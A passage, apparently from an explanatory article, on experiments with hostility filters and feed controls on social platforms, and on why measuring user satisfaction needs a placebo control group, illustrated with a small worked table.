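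People who were offered the filter were more satisfied with the platform. But those who chose to use it rated the posts as more hostile than similar people who had not been offered it did. In a second experiment, people who saw only positive posts rated them as more hostile than people who saw a mix of positive and negative ones did.

Alqabandi and colleagues think the choice raised people's expectations, so they judged the posts more critically. They also suggest that people may have been trying to train the algorithm. If so, someone might have called a post hostile to see less content like it, without finding it especially hostile. The second experiment raises another problem for filters. If people judge each post against the others in their feed, they may start objecting to milder posts once the worst are gone.

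The comparison among people who wanted the filter is less reliable than the one between the two randomly assigned halves, because the researchers had to find comparable people in a group that never got to choose. Those people might still have differed in how sensitive they were to hostility.

The increase in satisfaction seems to conflict with the slider experiment, in which people who ignored the control gained nothing. The results may differ because people in the slider experiment rated a feed, while people in this one rated a platform. A person might give a platform credit for offering a filter and still dislike the posts. The offer of a filter was also harder to overlook than a slider in the corner of the screen.

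### Why a satisfaction score needs a placebo group

If people are more satisfied with a feed after they adjust it, the adjustment may have improved the feed, or they may have liked adjusting it. A study can separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to no control, a placebo or a working control. Suppose each group's average satisfaction on a seven-point scale is as follows.

| Group | Average satisfaction |
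|---|---|
| No control | 4.4 |
| Placebo control | 4.8 |
| Working control | 5.0 |

The researchers can tell from the placebo group that only 0.2 points of the 0.6-point increase in satisfaction came from what the control did to the feed. Without that group, they would report that the control raised satisfaction by the full 0.6 points. A control that did nothing could have produced the same increase if people had believed in it strongly enough.

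MovieLens users rated their tuned lists without this comparison. The 2025 experiment suggests that the placebo effect is often small, so it may not account for a gain of a point or more. But most people in that experiment ignored the slider. Researchers often tell participants to use a control and explain what it should do, which could produce stronger expectations.

The placebo also has to do nothing useful beyond looking like a real control. The random slider in 2018 may have failed this test by giving people more posts to read. The 2025 study included a shuffled feed without a slider to check whether shuffling itself had any benefit. A convincing placebo is easier to make for a button like "Not interested", because people don't expect an immediate change. Mozilla used a placebo button and compared the recommendations that followed, so its main result didn't depend on how people felt.

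A sixty-second test of a slider can't show how long a placebo effect lasts. People who use a broken control for months may eventually notice and stop trusting it, or they may keep blaming themselves.
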